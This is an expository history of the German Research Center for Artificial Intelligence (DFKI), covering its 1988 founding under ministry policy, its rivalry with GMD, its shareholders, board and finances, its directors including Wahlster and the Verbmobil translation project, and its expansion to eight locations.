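# The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI): founding, ownership, leadership and Industrie 4.0

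## The founding of DFKI, from archives and accounts of the time

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (Deutsches Forschungszentrum für Künstliche Intelligenz, DFKI) is a nonprofit research company that develops AI methods and uses them to build prototypes and software, much of it for industry. It opened in 1988 in Kaiserslautern and Saarbrücken, two university cities in the southwest of West Germany, and has since added sites in Bremen, Lower Saxony and Darmstadt. DFKI's *Company Profile* lists about 960 staff, 600 graduate students and more than 560 research projects.

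DFKI is a GmbH, a German limited liability company whose shareholders risk only what they put in. Because it has nonprofit status, any surplus stays in the research. It is called a public-private partnership because private firms and public research bodies hold the shares together, and governments sit with them on the supervisory board. Its funding is also unusual. DFKI has no institutional funding, according to DFKI's *Newsletter* (2008). Such funding keeps a research institution running from year to year whatever projects it wins, while project funding ends when a defined piece of work is done. The reason DFKI has none goes back to the mid-1980s, when the federal research ministry had grown tired of institutions it could not close.

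### AI in West Germany around 1984

AI had a poor reputation in West German universities. In *Vom Schmuddelkind zum Fachbereich* ("From grubby child to department"), Bürckert and Furbach, two researchers who lived through the period, recall professors of mathematics and computing who called the field unscientific at best, and young scientists who pursued it as a hobby outside their institutes. They admit that their account is subjective, and Bürckert later worked at DFKI. They attribute the later improvement to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build a new kind of computer for AI, and to the European Community's Esprit programme. In a footnote, they correct this and credit the money that came with the programmes.

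Much of the excitement was about expert systems, which solve problems in a narrow field by applying rules and facts taken from human specialists. German developers tried them on tasks such as monitoring a sewage plant at Bayer and handling faults in computer networks at Siemens.

In 1984 the ministry announced 200 million DM for "knowledge processing and pattern recognition". By 1990 it had paid out 151 million, of which 77.3 million went to knowledge-based systems and 73.7 million to pattern recognition. These figures come from Jakob Tschandl, whose chapter in a Deutsches Museum volume is the fullest account of the policy behind DFKI. The chapter covers the expert systems group at GMD (Gesellschaft für Mathematik und Datenverarbeitung), the federal computing research center near Bonn, and relies a good deal on an interview with Thomas Christaller, who led the group from 1987. It therefore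 gives largely GMD's view of events, which matters more once GMD and DFKI become rivals.

To get the ministry's money for expert systems, researchers had to work in joint projects (*Verbundvorhaben*) with companies, which paid part of the cost. Christaller coordinated one of these projects, WEREX, whose partners included Siemens, the software house ADV/Orga and two universities. The project was meant to make BABYLON, GMD's expert system shell, run on the computers that companies already had. A shell is the program without the knowledge, which each customer would add.

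The ministry approved WEREX in August 1985, more than a year late. BABYLON was written in LISP, a programming language that German companies hardly used, and for a long time it ran only on special LISP machines. The partners spent much of the project learning the language. Christaller also complained that the ministry's rules favored work that the firms expected to profit from, which made them a poor fit for a basic tool. In 1990 he counted 60 installations, most of them in research and development. Tschandl reasonably concludes that the project had missed its real aim of getting BABYLON into everyday use.

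### A center with a breaking point

In October 1985, before these results were available, research minister Heinz Riesenhuber received a report on the future of publicly funded research in information technology. It came from a working group of five scientists under Hans-Joachim Queisser, including Norbert Szyperski of GMD. The Queisser commission wanted the big federal research centers to do more research and some of them to change subject. According to Tschandl, who draws on a ministry framework paper of 1986, staff should work on one topic for at least three years and no more than ten, and no contract between an institute and a company should stop researchers from joining a different company or starting their own. The ministry also planned to cut its direct grants to industry and put more project money into research institutions.

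Another proposal, which Tschandl takes from Petra Ahrweiler's 1995 study of German AI research, was for temporary institutes. Research centers and companies would second staff to a single large project, and the staff would return to their employers when it ended.

This led the ministry to plan "centers of excellence", in which several companies and academic scientists would do research together and from which the state would eventually withdraw its funding. The ministry had in mind American models and ICOT, the institute that ran Japan's Fifth Generation project. It intended to turn some existing institutions into centers and to found others, with AI as the first field.

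Steffen Isensee, the ministry official responsible for AI, told researchers in 1986 that a center was coming. They organized quickly. The German computing society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik, set up a working group on the structure of AI research and elected Christaller its chair, which gave a GMD man a say in the design of GMD's future competitor. On 27 August 1986 he and his GMD colleague Katharina Morik were among those who went to the ministry to hear the terms:

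- Construction would start in 1988, when most of the joint projects were due to have ended.
- The ministry would not prescribe research topics, but it wanted to shape the procedure for selecting them.
- Industry and the ministry would finance the center together.
- After 10 to 15 years the ministry would give up both its financial and its legal responsibility.

Isensee called this last point a *Sollbruchstelle*, an engineering term for a point where a part is designed to break. The word comes from Christaller and Morik's account, not from a ministry paper. His reason was the ministry's bad experience with permanent institutions. An institution's subject could go out of date, but its staff could not move to other work and its costs continued. Tschandl suspects that he meant GMD in particular.

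Riesenhuber made the same case publicly two years later, at GMD's twentieth anniversary. He argued that new institutions are extraordinarily hard to abolish and tend to outlive their task, so whoever founds one should think about its end at the start. People in an "institute for a limited time" should know that their mission is fascinating but limited. He also argued that public money should be just enough to get companies over a threshold they would not cross alone, and never enough to let them relax. "An entrepreneur who relaxes is in danger," he said. He named the AI institute in Kaiserslautern and Saarbrücken as an example of the new structures.

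Federal funding did not end on schedule. According to DFKI's newsletter, twenty years after the founding the federal government was still paying a third of a project budget that DFKI received in five-year blocks. The Länder (the German federal states) and the shareholders paid the other two thirds. The ministry had kept the funding formally limited but continued to renew it.

### What the researchers objected to

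Most AI researchers liked the idea of bringing their scattered field together in one place. They also thought that small and medium-sized companies, which could not afford basic research, needed someone to do it for them. But they objected to the terms, above all fixed-term contracts. They wanted permanent posts and to be able to plan their lives, without having to hunt for the next project or worry about whether an idea would sell.

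The ministry differed on this because it wanted turnover. Riesenhuber expected knowledge to reach industry mainly when scientists moved there. In his 1988 speech he conceded that a research center suffers when it must keep replacing experienced people, but, as Tschandl notes, he did not explain how the policy would affect the people themselves. Jobs in GMD's expert systems group were not secure either, because the group had tied contracts to the length of projects from the beginning.

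The researchers also argued that a center with more than 20 scientists was unrealistic because West Germany and West Berlin did not have that many qualified people to spare. The scientists would have to come from the universities, they said, and the training of the next generation would suffer. They proposed building the center up in stages, and DFKI roughly followed this course. DFKI's *Wissenschaftlich-Technischer Jahresbericht 1989* (1990), its scientific report for the first full year, gives "more than twenty" scientists, about the limit the researchers had named, and a goal of about 100 staff at the end of the building-up phase.

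They also feared that a center would weaken existing AI research and teaching. There is little early evidence of how DFKI affected the universities, but it did borrow computing resources from one of them. Until DFKI's own computers arrived in December 1989, one of its projects ran on machines belonging to a research group at the University of Kaiserslautern.

The critics' last complaint was that the center had chosen the wrong subjects. They wrote that expert systems were not really a central field of AI and that deductive databases (databases that can draw conclusions from what they store) were marginal. Both were short-term subjects, while vision, robotics and knowledge representation were missing. This was an odd complaint from a group whose chair worked on expert systems. Tschandl suggests that either most of the researchers did basic research and had little to do with expert systems,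 or they were trying to keep the center from becoming too applied. The second explanation seems more likely for Christaller and Morik, though the record is inconclusive.

The ministry replied that it would leave the content to others. The critics got part of what they wanted, since the three ministry projects at DFKI in 1989 included work on knowledge representation. ARC-TEC dealt with knowledge for technical expert systems, WIP with the automatic planning of text and pictures, and WINO with languages for describing concepts and with the representation of time and space. DFKI did not add robotics until 2006, with its Bremen site.

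### The founding in 1988

The partners signed the founding contracts on 4 July 1988. The joint projects should have ended by then, but several had started late and the last ran into 1989. Riesenhuber's ministry was still evaluating them when he declared the approach sound but said it could not continue in the same form. Christaller offered to share what the coordinators had learned but found little interest. The decision to found DFKI therefore rested on a conviction about how science and industry should work together, and hardly at all on evidence that the joint projects had succeeded.

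The case for Kaiserslautern and Saarbrücken was that both had university chairs in AI, some of which used BABYLON. Kaiserslautern had also been the base of Peter Raulefs, the leading figure in early West German university work on expert systems. But other Länder wanted a center too, and the choice of location turned into a political conflict, which Tschandl mentions in a footnote and expressly leaves aside. Although the policy had been to concentrate AI in one place, other Länder got institutions as well. Bavaria founded FORWISS, a center for knowledge-based systems. Ulm, in Baden-Württemberg, got an institute for applied knowledge processing called FAW, and North Rhine-Westphalia set up a research network. These joined a laboratory in Hamburg and GMD's own AI department in an association of German AI institutes.

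DFKI's report for 1989 lists its eleven founding shareholders. Nine were companies: ADV/Orga, AEG, IBM, Insiders, Krupp-Atlas, Mannesmann-Kienzle, Nixdorf, Philips and Siemens. The other two were public research organizations, GMD and the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, which runs institutes for applied research. No government is on the list. GMD, Siemens and ADV/Orga had been partners in WEREX, and Christaller credited the project with bringing ADV/Orga into DFKI.

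The group changed quickly. ADV/Orga was in financial trouble by the end of the decade, and the French company Sema bought it in 1990. DFKI (1992) still lists eleven names, but with Sema in place of ADV/Orga and Daimler-Benz in place of AEG. DFKI (1994) lists nine, without Philips and Siemens-Nixdorf.

The scientific plan came from three professors, Jörg Siekmann, Michael M. Richter and Wolfgang Wahlster, who would later run DFKI. In 1987 they wrote that the center should create "intelligent specialist systems" with "everyday intelligence" as well as expert knowledge of a narrow field. DFKI's *AI pioneer, professor, editor congratulations to Joerg Siekmann on his 80th birthday* quotes the passage, and calls Siekmann a founding father and the company's fifth employee. The passage reads like a reply to the complaint of 1986 that expert systems were too small a goal. The common sense the three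 men wanted was far beyond any program of the time.

Gerhard Barth became the first managing director. By 1989 he was responsible for science and technology, and Friedrich Wendl ran the commercial side. Besides the three ministry projects, DFKI had two with shareholder companies. Barth and Wendl deliberately took on few outside contracts because they feared these would distract from building a center for "application-oriented basic research". Dependence on project grants caused problems from the start. Written approval for ARC-TEC came so late that hiring fell behind and part of the year's money went unspent. The computers did not arrive until the end of December, so the team worked on theory and wrote almost no software.

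### GMD as owner and rival

GMD owned a share in DFKI, and both were meant to do pre-competitive research, between basic science and finished products. DFKI had to win projects to fund its work. The federal government paid 90 percent of GMD's costs, according to *Die Spezifität der Entwicklungspfade in der Biotechnologie und der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, Gebhardt and Giesecke's 1997 comparison of German biotechnology and AI.

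Public statements were friendly. Christaller wrote in September 1988 that AI had so many unsolved problems that more scientists could only be welcome, and that GMD saw DFKI as "an interesting research partner". Isensee pointed out in 1990 that a shareholder could influence DFKI's scientific direction and see its work at first hand. His example of cooperation was TASSO, a GMD project on reasoning with imprecise knowledge that was to be part of a larger joint project with DFKI. Christaller did not mention DFKI when he summarized TASSO in 1994.

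By then Isensee had left the post. Bernd Reuse took over in 1991 and, as Christaller remembers it, wanted to move all federally funded AI research in western Germany to DFKI and dissolve the GMD group. Werner Gries, two levels above Reuse in the ministry, became chair of GMD's supervisory board the same year and prevented the closure for the time being. But the ministry stopped approving the group's applications, and the group turned to companies and European grants. Tschandl's only source for this is Christaller, speaking thirty years later about a decision that had hurt him, and Reuse might describe it quite differently. If Christaller's account is right, the 1986 fear that a new center would drain existing AI research came true at GMD.

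GMD dissolved the expert systems group around 1998, and by 2001 the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft had absorbed GMD itself. DFKI was at most one cause. Volkswagen's software subsidiary had failed to sell BABYLON, GMD's supercomputer project had also disappointed, and interest in expert systems had collapsed everywhere. But DFKI gave politicians an alternative to point to when they asked GMD to justify itself. These events ran against Riesenhuber's argument that permanent institutions are nearly impossible to close, since GMD was permanent and DFKI, which had the breaking point, has outlasted it.

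### The evaluation of 1994

The consulting firm Arthur D. Little evaluated the AI funding programme ten years after it began. It rated the programme above average at building and preserving research infrastructure and at strengthening Germany as a place for AI research, but below average on transfer and practical application. It also found the commercial use of the results unsatisfactory. Reuse replied, in effect, that infrastructure and basic research had been the task of the 1980s and that the needs of business would now set the goals. That is hard to reconcile with the joint projects, which had been designed to get companies involved.

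The verdict covered all of the ministry's AI funding, including projects that ended in 1989, when DFKI had barely hired its first teams, so it cannot be used to judge DFKI.

Three years later, Gebhardt and Giesecke judged technology transfer in AI more favorably. They thought its timing had been about right and that German companies had worked with German institutes instead of buying the technology in America. But they were comparing AI with biotechnology, where German drug companies had bought from America, and they counted a good deal of ordinary automation and software as AI, so their judgment conflicts less with the earlier one than it seems to. They say little about DFKI itself. They count it among the central actors in German AI, as one of the consortia with industrial participation that arose alongside GMD, and later remark in parentheses that its location in Kaiserslautern isolated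 it from industry. They give no figures for how much this mattered.

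## Ownership, supervision and money, from accounts and public registers

DFKI started with eleven shareholders and now has about three times as many, most of them companies. The federal and state governments own no shares, but they supply most of its funding.

### What the shareholders own

DFKI's share capital is €2,080,000. *Jahresabschluss zum Geschäftsjahr vom 01.01.2020 bis zum 31.12.2020*, DFKI's full accounts for 2020, divides this into 40 shares of €52,000. According to *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, its balance sheet for the end of 2025, DFKI held €364,000 of the capital itself, down from €416,000 a year earlier. At €52,000 a share, DFKI held seven shares at the end of 2025, one fewer than the year before, and outsiders held 33. DFKI keeps its own shares only until it finds suitable companies to take them. In 2020 it transferred four, to the chipmaker NVIDIA, the laboratory supplier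 Sartorius, the pipeline inspection firm Rosen and a subsidiary of the engineering group Bilfinger.

The 2020 accounts give the number of shareholders as 33, three of them public, but do not name those three. Apart from the ministries' representatives, that year's supervisory board had members from 28 companies, the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft and the universities of Kaiserslautern, Saarbrücken and Bremen. Deutsche Börse, the stock exchange operator, had a right to a seat but chose not to use it. Including it, these organizations also number 33. The public shareholders were almost certainly the three universities, and each shareholder seems to have had one unit and one seat.

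Section 3 of DFKI's articles of association commits it to nonprofit purposes as defined in the tax code, and the Kaiserslautern tax office has confirmed this status every year since 1990. The tax code requires such companies to ban profit payouts in their articles. In a typical version, from AlgorithmWatch (2023), a nonprofit GmbH that studies automated decision-making, shareholders may receive no share of the profits and no other benefit from the company's funds. When they leave, they get back no more than their paid-in capital and the value of their contributions in kind. In 2020, an unusually good year, DFKI made a profit of €4.7 million, and its shareholders voted to put practically all the money available into reserves.

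Companies buy shares in DFKI for reasons other than financial return. The reinsurer Munich Re bought its share for an undisclosed price. According to DFKI's *Munich Re to become a shareholder in the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the sale also needed the approval of all existing shareholders. Munich Re hoped to get the latest research to its employees, and had already worked with DFKI on judging storm damage from aerial images. When NVIDIA joined, DFKI reported that the company wanted to explore research that could benefit from its kind of computing. NVIDIA was also a supplier, since DFKI's data center in Kaiserslautern already ran on its machines.

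Many companies work with DFKI without owning a share. Sartorius had a joint laboratory there in 2019, a year before it became a shareholder. According to the 2020 accounts, shareholders commission research on the same terms as non-shareholders. Google has been a shareholder since 2015 and regularly gives DFKI research contracts, according to DFKI. DFKI's *AI for the Cloud* announced four more projects funded by Google. A share adds a seat on the supervisory board, which gives the shareholder an early view of the center's plans.

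Holding shares in DFKI does not add a claim to research results. DFKI undertakes to share the results of publicly funded work without discrimination, in line with EU rules. Its registered purpose, which Implisense's *Deutsches Forschungszentrum für Künstliche Intelligenz GmbH* reproduces, is to pass knowledge on to the general public, universities and "interested companies", among others, and does not single out shareholders. Ownership of results from paid contracts, however, normally depends on what the parties agree, and DFKI does not publish the terms.

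The accounts do not list the owners of one shareholder, KIBG (Künstliche Intelligenz Beteiligungen GmbH, roughly "AI Holdings"). It was probably not a DFKI subsidiary, since it does not appear among the companies in which DFKI held a stake in 2020. Its managing director that year was Stephan Busemann, whom DFKI lists as associate head of one of its language technology departments. Its board delegate in 2026 is Reinhard Karger, who was DFKI's spokesperson when Munich Re joined. KIBG may therefore be a way for DFKI's own people to hold a unit.

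### The board, the managers and the outside reviewers

The supervisory board oversees the managing directors. In 2026 DFKI lists 38 members, each with the body that sent them:

| Group | Seats | Members include |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 27 | Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, SAP, Intel, Deutsche Telekom, BMW, Volkswagen, Bosch, Airbus, Munich Re, KIBG |
| Universities and Fraunhofer | 5 | Kaiserslautern-Landau, Saarland, Bremen, TU Darmstadt, Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft |
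| Länder ministries | 5 | Rhineland-Palatinate, Saarland, Bremen, Lower Saxony, Hesse |
| Federal research ministry | 1 | BMFTR |

Schleswig-Holstein, which pays for research at DFKI's branch in Lübeck, has no seat.

On 20 November 2025 the board elected Oscar-Werner Reif, head of corporate research at Sartorius, as its chair for three years. Lutz Rumkorf of the science ministry of Rhineland-Palatinate became his deputy. According to DFKI (2025), their predecessors, Ferri Abolhassan of Deutsche Telekom and Elena Yorgova-Ramanauskas of Saarland's economics ministry, did not stand again when their terms ended but stayed on the board. In 2020 the chair also came from a company and the deputy from one of the two founding Länder, so this looks like a custom.

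The board met twice in 2020, as did its smaller executive committee, which had at most eight members. The chair and deputy kept in touch with management between meetings. A proposal to enlarge the committee to ten failed that summer because only 22 votes were cast, too few for a valid decision. Reif and Rumkorf both sat on this committee before their election. Board members received no pay.

DFKI still has two managing directors, now Antonio Krüger for science and technology and Helmut Ditzer for the commercial side. A scientific advisory board of outside experts examines the state-funded projects twice a year. In 2020 a computer scientist from the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam replaced one from ETH Zurich on the board. Another departing member came from the University of Oldenburg, which DFKI counts among its close partners, so some of the outside experts have had closer ties to DFKI than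 others.

### The money in 2025

Organizations that lobby the German parliament or government must disclose their public grants in the Bundestag's lobby register. DFKI's entry for 2025 (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026) lists 22 grants above €10,000, totaling about €71 million, with each amount reported as a narrow range. Its entry for 2024 (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025) lists 24 grants totaling about €73 million.

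| Source of grants (€ million) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal research ministry | 26.8 | 25.5 |
| Federal economics ministry | 13.6 | 9.1 |
| Six Länder | 13.2 | 17.8 |
| European Commission | 9.8 | 8.6 |
| Other ministries and public bodies | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Total, rounded | 73 | 71 |

The economics ministry cut its grants to DFKI by a third, and the German states made up for the cut. Saarland raised its funding from about €1.2 million to €3.2 million, and Rhineland-Palatinate raised its from €1.2 million to €3.1 million.

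DFKI's total output in 2025 was €93.8 million, so the public grants in the register would equal about three quarters of it. This share is approximate because the register records grants for a calendar year, while total output is the value of work done in that year, whenever the money arrives. DFKI also passes some EU money on to its partners in joint projects, and it held €4.2 million for them at the end of 2025. If the register includes such money, the true public share is a little lower.

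The 2020 accounts break down that year's project volume of €64.6 million by source. The federal government, the Länder and the EU supplied 80 percent. Industry supplied 13.8 percent, down from 20.2 percent in 2019, and management blamed the pandemic for the drop. There is no equivalent industry figure for 2025, so it would be wrong to assume that companies paid all of the remaining quarter of the funding.

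Total output also differs greatly from revenue, which was €119.6 million in 2025. DFKI books revenue when it completes and settles a project. Until then, it carries the work on its balance sheet as unfinished, valued at direct costs plus 35 percent of overheads. Ignoring margins and overheads, a project that costs €1 million a year for three years brings in no revenue in the first two years but adds €1 million to unfinished work in each. In the third year, revenue is €3 million and unfinished work falls by €2 million. Output is revenue plus the change in unfinished work, so it is €1 million every year.

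DFKI finished many projects in 2025. Its stock of unfinished work fell by €25.8 million, and subtracting this from revenue gives the output of €93.8 million. In 2024 the stock had grown by €8.0 million, and adding this to revenue of €88.2 million gives output of €96.2 million. Revenue therefore grew by more than a third in 2025, although the amount of work shrank slightly.

DFKI lost €331,000 in 2024 and had a surplus of €48,000 in 2025. The loss would have been about €753,000 without a credit under "other taxes". In 2025 staff costs fell by €3.4 million, more than output did. Neither result matters much for a company with €29 million in reserves. The cash balance is more of a concern, as it fell from €13.9 million to €6.4 million in a year. DFKI needs cash to pay salaries while it waits for federal grants, which arrive after it has submitted its costs for the quarter.

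### Grants that look like institutional funding

DFKI still states in the lobby register that it receives no institutional funding. The federal grants are consistent with this, because ministries award each one on a separate application and under the usual conditions for project funding.

The Länder grants are harder to classify. Bremen's €2.4 million is a grant "on the basis of a project application" to promote AI research at the Bremen site, and the other five Länder use the same wording for their own sites. That description covers everything a DFKI site exists to do, and all six Länder paid in both years. In 2020 the Länder also lent staff and provided space and infrastructure free of charge.

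However, institutional budgets do not usually vary as much as these grants. Saarland's grant nearly tripled in a year, while Hesse's fell by about a quarter. DFKI also has to apply for the grants, and no Land has promised to pay indefinitely. DFKI's statement is correct as a matter of legal form, but the site grants partly serve as institutional funding. Even if they all counted as institutional funding, they would cover only about a fifth of output, far below the 90 percent that GMD once received from the federal government.

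Germany's university-based AI competence centers have more secure funding. The research ministry built them up for machine learning. One of them, BIFOLD at the Technical University of Berlin, grew out of two earlier centers. The ministry had supported one of its predecessors since 2014, according to idw's *Die Kompetenzzentren im Überblick*. BIFOLD had more than 70 scientists and combined basic research with teaching. In early March 2021 the ministry announced long-term funding for five such centers, according to the moderator of a press briefing in Science Media Center's *Transkript* (2021).

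In its 2020 accounts, DFKI described itself as one of six national competence centers and regarded the other five as rivals. Management warned that they could take grants away from DFKI, especially for basic research. It planned to win joint projects with them by stressing that DFKI had lasted over 30 years while they were temporary. Krüger signed that report on 30 April 2021, nearly two months after the ministry had promised five of the six centers long-term money. DFKI was evidently the one left out. It still had to apply for its next grant.

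### Whether the owners steer the research

Companies hold 27 of the 38 board seats, yet in 2020 they paid for about 14 percent of the project volume. This raises the concern that they can steer publicly funded research toward their own needs. RICAIP's *German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence*, a profile by a partner research center, assumes that they do, stating that the presence of BMW, Google and others among the shareholders "determines the focus of its research and innovation activities". RICAIP presents this as a point in DFKI's favor and gives no example. When Google bought its share, Vijayan (2015), in *Google Acquires Stake in German AI Research Organization*, presumed that it wanted to strengthen its own AI. That is probably right, but it was a journalist's guess about Google's motive and doesn't show what DFKI did afterward.

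Industry's money also matters more to DFKI than its share of the total suggests. Many public grants cover only part of a project's cost, and DFKI pays the rest largely from what it earns on industrial contracts. In 2020 management listed a shortage of this money among the company's main risks, because without it DFKI might have to turn down public projects too. A research department that wants public money for its own ideas therefore has a reason to keep industrial customers happy. Gifts bring in much less. Intel gave between €330,000 and €340,000 for basic research in 2025, less than half a percent of output.

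Public bodies sit on the board, but the ministries have only six seats and would lose any vote in which the companies voted together. Outside experts on the advisory board review the state-funded projects and can judge whether a project is good science, but a good project could still mainly serve one shareholder. I think the mix of companies is a stronger safeguard. No single firm appears to hold more than one unit in 33, and the shareholders include rivals such as BMW and Volkswagen, or Google and Microsoft, which would find it hard to agree on a research topic that favored one of them. The companies do share an interest in applied work, so the most plausible effect of their majority is to favor such work in general.

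The government's real power over DFKI comes from its grants, which it has frozen before. A federal rule forbids organizations that depend on its grants to pay their staff better than comparable public employees. After the Federal Audit Office reported on the research ministry's grants in May 2017, that ministry and then the economics ministry froze funding for DFKI. They lifted the freeze provisionally in early 2018, on condition that DFKI prove by the end of November that it complied. DFKI built a database that compared every employee's contract and job with public pay scales. By 2020 it needed exemptions from the finance ministry to employ its two managing directors, whose pay the ministry set at grades from the scale for senior civil servants. Management complained that the rule was driving away AI experts, and ranked the possible loss and repayment of grants first among DFKI's risks.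 The dispute was about salaries, not research topics, but it leaves little doubt that the government could shut DFKI down by withholding grants.

Accounts and public registers would show little of any influence over research topics. Accounts record what a project cost and who paid, but not who suggested it, which proposals the executive committee talked the managers out of, or what a researcher never proposed because no company would be interested. A long list of projects on factories or cars is also weak evidence of such influence, since the ministries wanted applied research from the beginning.

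Companies can also influence DFKI's research less directly, without involving the board. In the 2020 accounts, DFKI says it tries to help shape public funding programmes by contributing its knowledge of current research and of industry's needs. If it succeeds, a company's wishes can end up in a ministry's call for proposals, and DFKI can then apply for the money in open competition. The lobby register shows only a small lobbying effort, with a tenth of a full-time post and between €10,000 and €20,000 in 2025. But it names seven people who represent DFKI's interests, including Krüger and Wahlster, and researchers of their standing also advise governments in their own right.

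## Leadership and sites, from the center's own reports

DFKI's chief executive is the managing director for science and technology, who also chairs the management. Five people have held the job since 1988, including Wolfgang Wahlster, who held it for more than twenty years.

Gerhard Barth, DFKI's first director, came from a professorship in Stuttgart and led the center from 1988 to 1992. According to the CV in Austria-Forum's *Gerhard Barth*, DFKI had some 200 researchers and a budget of about €10 million a year in his time. The headcount probably includes students, because Boon (1994), in *DFKI-Publications*, still gives about 100 researchers as the goal. Barth then went to Daimler-Benz to run a research department with ten times DFKI's budget. Daimler-Benz had just become a DFKI shareholder, so Barth was an early example of the movement from science to industry that Riesenhuber had hoped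 for.

Barth and Friedrich Wendl, the commercial director, signed DFKI's annual report in April 1992. Wendl alone signed the preface to DFKI's *Wissenschaftlich-Technischer Jahresbericht 1992*. Detlev Ruland was chair of the management by May 1994, as his signature in DFKI (1994) shows, but the exact dates of his term are uncertain.

The start of Wahlster's term is also uncertain. DFKI's *Curriculum Vitae Wahlster* lists him as CEO from 1996, while DFKI's *News 1_2019* (2019) gives 1997. When he left, DFKI (2019) credited him with 22 years leading the company, which also suggests early 1997. An appointment in late 1996 that took effect in the new year would explain both dates, but that is a guess. He had been the company's scientific director in Saarbrücken since 1988.

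Wahlster handed over the leadership of DFKI to Jana Koehler on 1 February 2019. The search for a successor to take over both DFKI and Wahlster's chair of AI at Saarland University had begun in 2017 with an international advertisement. Koehler had been a researcher at DFKI from 1990 to 1996. She later worked at IBM's Swiss laboratory and the lift maker Schindler, and taught in Lucerne.

Her term lasted nine months. On 7 November 2019 she and the supervisory board agreed to end it, and the board appointed Antonio Krüger the same day. "But there was clearly too little time for my scientific focus," she said in DFKI's announcement (2019). That is the only explanation on record, and it comes from a press release about a departure by mutual consent, where disagreements are seldom disclosed. It is still plausible, because she had taken on a professorship and a company of 1,000 people at once, and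 she stayed at DFKI to lead a new research department on business processes and production.

The board also chose a new chair at the same meeting. Gabriël Clemens of the Saarland energy company VSE succeeded Hans-Albert Aukes, who represented the research ministry. The custom of choosing the chair from a company therefore seems fairly recent.

Krüger was an internal candidate. He had studied and earned his doctorate in Saarbrücken, co-founded a software company there and headed DFKI's retail technology laboratory. His field, like Wahlster's, is human-machine interaction.

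### Dialogue with computers, and Verbmobil

Wahlster received his doctorate in Hamburg in 1981 with a thesis on dialogue systems that can explain themselves, according to DFKI's *Professor Wahlster als einer der 10 prägenden Köpfe der deutschen KI-Forschung ausgezeichnet* (2019). He also worked on user modeling, in which a program records what its user knows and wants and adapts its answers, so an expert and a beginner may get different replies to the same question. WIP, one of DFKI's first projects, applied similar ideas to instructions that combine text and pictures and won a European technology award in 1995.

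The largest test of this research was Verbmobil, a speech translation project that Wahlster directed from 1993 to 2000. Universities and companies across Germany worked on it with money from the research ministry. Wahlster stated the aim in the title of the paper that introduced the project, *Verbmobil Translation of Face-to-Face Dialogs*. Two people who did not share a language were to talk normally, for instance to arrange a business meeting, while the computer translated. Normal speech has no punctuation and is full of hesitations, corrections and unfinished sentences.

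Take the German sentence "Wir brauchen noch einen Termin". It went through the system roughly as follows:

1. The speech recognizer turned the sound into a network of possible words, each with a probability. It did not settle on one sentence, because an early mistake would have spoiled everything after it.
2. Another module analyzed melody, stress and pauses. With the stress on "noch", the sentence means that we need another appointment. With the stress on "Termin", it means that we still need one. The pauses also helped to show where a sentence ended.
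3. A repair module looked for corrections, so that "on Monday, no, Tuesday" became "on Tuesday".
4. Several translation methods then worked side by side. One analyzed grammar and meaning in depth. Another used statistics from dialogues that people had already translated. A third only recognized what the speaker was doing, such as proposing a date, and filled in a standard phrase.
5. A selection module chose the most promising result, and a synthesizer spoke it.

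The parallel methods made up for each other's weaknesses. Deep analysis could capture fine differences in meaning but often failed on broken sentences, while the cruder methods lost nuance but almost always produced some output.

Wahlster then directed SmartKom (1999 to 2003), which combined speech with other ways of communicating, such as gestures, and SmartWeb, which let people ask web services questions while on the move. In 2001 he received the German Future Prize, awarded by the federal president, for his work on language technology and user interfaces.

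Wahlster has also said that principles behind early Google Translate originated at DFKI. This overstates DFKI's role. The translator that Google introduced in 2006 was statistical, and researchers at IBM in the United States had worked out the basic statistical method around 1990. Verbmobil, a project that Wahlster directed, helped to develop the method, but most of that work happened at the technical university in Aachen, a project partner. Franz Josef Och worked on Verbmobil's statistical translation there as a doctoral student and later led Google's translation team.

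### From two sites to eight locations

DFKI describes its locations as sites, laboratories and branch offices, without defining the terms. The lists in DFKI's *News 2_2019* (2019), DFKI (2022) and the current company profile show how their status changed:

| Location | 2019 | November 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiserslautern | Site | Site | Site |
| Saarbrücken | Site | Site | Site |
| Bremen | Site | Site | Site |
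| Lower Saxony (Osnabrück and Oldenburg) | Laboratory | Site | Site |
| Darmstadt | None | Laboratory | Site |
| Berlin | Project office | Laboratory | Laboratory |
| Lübeck | None | Branch office | Laboratory |
| Trier | None | Branch office | Branch office |

In practice, a site seems to be a location whose Land helps run DFKI. DFKI's company profile names four Länder on the supervisory board (Rhineland-Palatinate, Saarland, Bremen and Lower Saxony), and each has a site. The profile omits Hesse, where Darmstadt lies, although DFKI's list of board members includes Hesse's ministry. Berlin and Schleswig-Holstein have only laboratories and no seat on the board. According to DFKI's *Managing Directors & Management Board*, four of the sites have their own executive director, but Darmstadt, the newest, does not. Trier, the one remaining branch office, is in a Land that already had a site. A second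 branch office, in St. Wendel in Saarland, was listed until 2021 but was no longer listed by late 2022.

A laboratory can be a step toward a site, as it was in Lower Saxony and Darmstadt. The push for new locations has come at least partly from the Länder. At his farewell in February 2019, Wahlster said more of them wanted a DFKI location, and he thanked three Länder governments for their support. Lower Saxony got its laboratory later that year, followed by Lübeck in 2021 and Darmstadt in 2022. A Land can get AI research more quickly this way than by founding an institute, and the site grants give it some say over where the money goes.

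The two original sites have kept much of their early character. Kaiserslautern, the registered office, does a good deal of work on documents, data and factories. Saarbrücken is strong in language, user interfaces and simulation. Bremen joined in 2006 with robotics, and its robots are meant for places people can hardly reach, such as the deep sea and other planets. DFKI also leads MAROKI, a northern German consortium for maritime robots. In 2026, DFKI's *Press Releases* reported that MAROKI was one of seven initiatives the federal government had picked for funding.

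The newer locations mostly build on what a local university already did well. Lübeck works on medicine, Darmstadt on the foundations of AI and on data systems, and Berlin on speech and language. In Trier, Ralph Bergmann's department studies systems that solve a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one. Osnabrück and Oldenburg work on subjects from autonomous machines to interactive learning, and in July 2026 Osnabrück gained a department called Intelligent Markets.

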